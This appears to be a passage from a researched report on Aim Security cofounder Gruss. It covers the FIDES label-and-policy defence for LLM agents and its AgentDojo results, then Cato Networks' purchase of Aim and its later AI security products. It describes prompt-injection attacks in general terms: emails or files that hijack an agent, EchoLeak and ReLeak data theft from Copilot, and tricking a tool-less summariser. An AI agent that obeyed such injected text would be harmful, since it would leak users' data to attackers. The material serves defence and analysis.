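The redesign Gruss called for was already under way. A month before his interview, Costa and colleagues published FIDES, a system that leaves the LLM unchanged and controls what the agent may do. FIDES labels each piece of data according to whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Once untrusted data enters a conversation, the whole conversation counts as untrusted. Before any action with serious consequences, ordinary code checks the labels against a fixed policy, which might forbid sending email to outside addresses in an untrusted conversation. An attacker's email cannot change this policy, even if it manipulates the LLM.

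On its own, such a rule would leave an agent unable to act as soon as it opened its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main LLM, which receives only a placeholder that it can pass to tools. If the agent needs information about the hidden text, a second LLM with no access to tools reads the text and returns an answer. Developers can restrict that answer to a fixed form. For example, the main LLM needs only a yes or no to determine whether an email requests a meeting, which leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions.

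Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, an unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 when its policies were switched off and for none when they were on. The protection made the agent considerably less useful, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
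|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about half the tasks on a simple average of the four settings, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and today's models would probably lose less. Better models cannot recover all of the loss, because FIDES deliberately blocked many of the banking tasks. Those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an attacker could have written.

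Separation also leaves some attacks possible. An email can still trick the second LLM into producing an empty or misleading summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes more broadly that false data can mislead an agent even if the agent follows no outside instructions, for example by supplying the wrong details for an action the user requested. The email with false bank details that Michael Bargury used against Copilot in 2024 could work this way.

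Gruss describes two routes to a redesign, and changing the application has stronger support than changing the model. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code over attempts to keep malicious text away from the LLM. He also repeats a rule that Willison helped formulate, that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more rights than that person. Pant and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply where a separate program decides which actions to allow. Changes inside the model are less certain to work. Developers already mark outside text with labels and separators, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these do not create a hard security boundary. More ambitious proposals would mark outside text in the model's internal representations, where an attacker could not forge the marking.

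### Whether companies were too afraid to use agents

Gruss told Goldman, "Every Fortune 500 I know is terrified of getting agents to production." These companies were his potential customers. He said he would be terrified too if he led a company introducing agents, and he thought this fear might explain why most organisations were only experimenting with them.

He gave no figures. He probably knew these companies mainly through their security staff, who were talking to Aim because they were worried, so his impression may have been accurate for those companies but not for large companies in general. Companies could also have been cautious in mid-2025 for reasons other than fear of attacks, since agents were much less capable than they are now and often failed at ordinary work.

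If the fear was widespread, it did not keep agents out of use for long. A little over a year later, Max Corbridge, who runs the security company Secure Agentics and so has an interest much like Gruss's, complained of nearly the opposite. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), he compared agents to the early web, when SQL injection was everywhere and adoption ran far ahead of security. Like Gruss, he was giving an impression rather than a measurement. OpenAI, however, did release its browser agent without waiting for a solution to prompt injection, which it described as an open problem.

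## The sale to Cato Networks and Gruss's position since

On 3 September 2025, less than three months after Aim published EchoLeak, Cato Networks announced that it had bought the company. It was Cato's first acquisition. Neither side disclosed the price, but most press estimates fell between $300 million and $400 million. There is no public record of the job Gruss took after the sale.

### Why Cato wanted Aim

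Shlomo Kramer, Cato's chief executive, had co-founded two well-known Israeli security companies, Check Point and Imperva, before co-founding Cato in 2015. According to CTech, Cato had 1,400 employees by the time of the sale, half of them in Israel, and investors had valued it at $4.8 billion that June.

Cato sells secure access service edge (SASE), which combines a company's networking and security in one cloud service. Companies traditionally bought and separately managed firewalls, routers and other equipment. A Cato customer instead connects its offices and employees' computers to Cato's network, where Cato's software checks who is connecting, inspects the traffic and sends it on. Contrary Research's *Cato Networks*, a company profile, lists the main parts as software that routes traffic over several connections, a cloud firewall, a web traffic filter and "zero-trust" access, which checks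 each user's right to reach an application rather than trusting everyone on the office network.

When an employee of a Cato customer writes to ChatGPT, the message usually crosses Cato's network. In its announcement of the sale, Cato Networks (2025) therefore called SASE a "primary control point for all AI interactions". But older security tools were poorly suited to judging what people write to AI systems, as Getz had argued about data loss prevention software. Aim had software for judging these messages, and its research team had just become well known for EchoLeak.

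In *Securing AI Transformation*, Kramer (2025) presented the purchase as the next step in a long sequence. The internet had led companies to buy firewalls, online software had led them to buy data loss prevention, and cloud computing and remote work had created the need for SASE. He expected AI to have a similar effect.

Cato's competitors were buying similar companies. CTech counted the Aim deal as the fifth acquisition in the field in about a year. Cisco had paid $500 million for Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks $700 million for Protect AI, and Tenable $100 million for the Israeli start-up Apex. About a month before the Aim deal, SentinelOne had bought Aim's rival Prompt Security for an estimated $250 million. CyberScoop described the sale as part of a wider consolidation of the security industry, in which Palo Alto Networks had also agreed to buy the identity-security company CyberArk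 for about $25 billion.

According to CTech's unnamed sources, Akamai and Check Point, Kramer's former company, also competed for Aim, but Cato offered more. Getz wrote that many companies had asked about buying Aim, but that he felt ready to sell only after meeting Kramer. CTech also reported that Cato hoped to list its shares on Nasdaq. A product for securing AI would probably have helped it attract investors.

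### What Cato paid

CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato Networks in advanced talks to acquire Aim Security* gave the first price estimate, $350–400 million, on 28 August 2025, while the companies were still negotiating. Both companies declined to comment. When Cato announced the deal six days later, CTech lowered its estimate to $300–350 million in cash and shares. The same day, Globes cited an estimate of $375 million from PitchBook, a database of private companies and their deals. The Times of Israel's *Israeli cyber unicorn Cato snaps up Tel Aviv AI security startup* put the price at around $350 million.

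Aim had raised $28 million in its two funding rounds. Dividing each estimate by that amount gives:

| Estimate | Price | Multiple of money raised |
|---|---|---|
| CTech, during the talks | $350–400 million | 12.5–14.3 |
| CTech, after the announcement | $300–350 million | 10.7–12.5 |
| PitchBook, as given by Globes | $375 million | 13.4 |
| The Times of Israel | about $350 million | 12.5 |

CTech's later range is probably the most reliable, because CTech published it after the deal was done and described how Cato would pay. PitchBook's figure is exactly the midpoint of CTech's first range, and The Times of Israel's matches the number in CTech's second headline, so both may derive from CTech's reporting rather than confirm it independently. The Startupim profile *Aim Security* lists a 28 August headline from the Israeli technology site Geektime that put the expected price much lower, at $200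 million, or 7.1 times the money raised. No later report repeated that figure.

The multiples do not show what Gruss earned, because the $28 million was the investors' money, not the founders', and it bought only part of the company. Suppose, as an illustration, that the investors had paid the $28 million for 40% of Aim and that Cato then bought the whole company for $350 million. If the proceeds were split by ownership, the investors would get $140 million, which is five times their money rather than 12.5 times. The founders and any employees with shares would divide the other $210 million.

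CTech named Getz, Gruss and the funds that had invested in Aim as the biggest beneficiaries of the sale. The size of Gruss's stake is not public. It is also not public whether investors were entitled to get their money back first, or whether part of the founders' payment depended on their staying at Cato, a condition that buyers of start-ups often include to keep founders from leaving.

The share portion makes his proceeds even harder to estimate. CTech wrote that Cato's latest funding round, which had grown to $409 million, was enough to cover the purchase. But CTech had earlier reported that about $120 million of that round would go to employees selling shares, which left Cato with roughly $290 million in new money, slightly less than the lowest price in CTech's final range. Cato may have had other cash, but the shortfall gave it a good reason to pay partly in shares. At the June valuation,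 $350 million was about 7% of Cato.

Cato was still a private company in September 2026, so its shareholders could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. That month, Globes' *Cato Networks completes $100m secondary offering* (2026) reported that employees and early investors had been able to sell some of their shares. Gruss may have been eligible if he had received shares and was still an employee, but there is no record of whether he took part.

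### Gruss's position

Getz wrote in a post on the day of the sale that he would report directly to Kramer and lead Cato's AI security products. He said the entire Aim team, including engineers, researchers and sales staff, would join Cato and continue supporting customers whatever other security products they used. He did not say what Gruss would do. Gruss appears in the post only in a photograph, with his old title, and as the unnamed "co-founder" in Getz's account of Aim's beginnings. Cato's announcement quotes Getz and does not mention Gruss.

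The number of people who moved is also uncertain. CTech put Aim's staff at around 30 and Globes at 40, while the Startupim profile lists 76. Startupim's figure is the least reliable, since the same profile gives the wrong founding year and describes the product as a beta version when large companies were already using it. The gap between 30 and 40 could come from headcounts taken a few months apart.

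Gruss presumably joined Cato in September 2025 as part of what Getz called the "entire Aim team." But no dated public statement gives his job there in 2025 or 2026, or confirms that he stayed. Eyal Heiman, not Gruss, is CTO of the combined company, and had run Cato's engineering group for six years before his promotion, according to FF News' *Cato Networks Names Eyal Heiman Chief Technology Officer*. Heiman oversees more than 400 developers, at least ten times the number of people Aim employed, according to press estimates.

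Older profiles do not establish Gruss's position since the sale. The Org still describes him as "currently" Aim's CTO. ICON lists him under the same title, although it has updated its page to mention the sale. Neither page dates his entry, and both entries probably predate the sale. Lennon's SecurityWeek article, *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*, also names him as Aim's CTO, but it covers the deal itself and so describes the job he was leaving.

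Getz's new position is much better documented than Gruss's. By March 2026 Getz was Cato's vice president of AI security and was speaking for its AI products. Gruss, who had explained EchoLeak to the press nine months earlier, does not appear in Cato's announcements. He may have left, but it is just as likely that he moved to a job without public duties, since large companies usually let only a few executives speak for each product.

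### Aim Labs under Cato

Itay Ravia continued to lead Aim's research division after the sale. Cato Networks' author biography, *Itay Ravia*, describes Ravia as head of Cato AI Labs, "formerly the research department of Aim Security".

The lab has continued to study Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Cato AI Labs had found three more zero-click ways to steal data from it. Like EchoLeak, all three relied on prompt injection through email, so they support Gruss's view that the weakness lies in the design of such products. Cato sells protection against these attacks, but the company that reported EchoLeak did too, and Microsoft confirmed that flaw. Vitaly Simonovich is the only named author, and nothing connects Gruss to the work.

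### Cato AI Security

When Cato bought Aim, it promised to build Aim's technology into its own platform by early 2026 and to move Aim's existing customers to it. Until then, customers could use Aim as a separate product. Cato kept to this schedule and launched Cato AI Security on 17 March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks rolls out Neural Edge and AI Security* (2026) confirmed that the product uses Aim's technology.

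Cato AI Security controls how employees use AI tools, protects the AI applications a company builds and places guardrails around AI agents. Aim offered all three functions before the sale. The main change is that customers can now manage these functions together with their other network security, under one set of rules. Marc Crudgington, a security executive at the logistics company Crane Worldwide, said in the launch announcement that this made his work less complex (Cato Networks, 2026), although Cato chose which customer to quote. Companies can also buy the product without the rest of Cato's service.

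At the same time, Cato introduced Neural Edge, which consists of Nvidia chips installed at more than 85 sites on its network. Software that judges a prompt by its meaning, rather than by forbidden words, has to run an AI model on the text while the employee waits. The chips let Cato run the model where it already inspects traffic and can block a message immediately. Cato argued that sending the text to an outside cloud gives less consistent results and means that decisions are made in one place and enforced in another. A start-up of Aim's size could hardly have built such a network, so access to it is probably the clearest technical benefit of the sale.

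Cato's launch announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the product stops or how often it raises a false alarm, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

Cato has since extended the product beyond its network. In October 2026, it introduced AI Endpoint, a program that companies install on employees' computers. Sencicle (2026) reported in *Cato Networks launches endpoint client* that the program covers browsers, desktop applications and local agents, and that Cato wanted to close gaps in visibility as staff moved beyond AI tools in the browser. A network can only inspect what passes through it, and an AI agent on a programmer's laptop can read files and run commands there without sending anything to Cato. Cato's September 2025 claim of "complete, 360-degree visibility into AI interactions" was therefore too strong, at least by the time it released AI Endpoint.

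On 17 November 2026, Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, a guardrail intended to stop an AI agent's harmful actions before they happen. It resembles the mandatory guardrails that Gruss suggested in 2025. Like FIDES, the Microsoft researchers' system, AgentSense checks what an agent is about to do. FIDES applies fixed rules, but Cato calls AgentSense an "AI guardrail", which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions.

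It is hard to tell how well Aim's technology has sold under Cato. In Globes' *Cato Networks annual recurring revenue exceeds $415m* (2026), Cato reported high demand for Cato AI Security but gave no sales figure for it. Cato's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, was growing at 46% in early 2025, before it bought Aim, at 43% in February 2026 and at 42% that July. Those rates are high for a company of Cato's size, but growth did not jump after the purchase. Aim's product may still be too small a part of the business to affect it.
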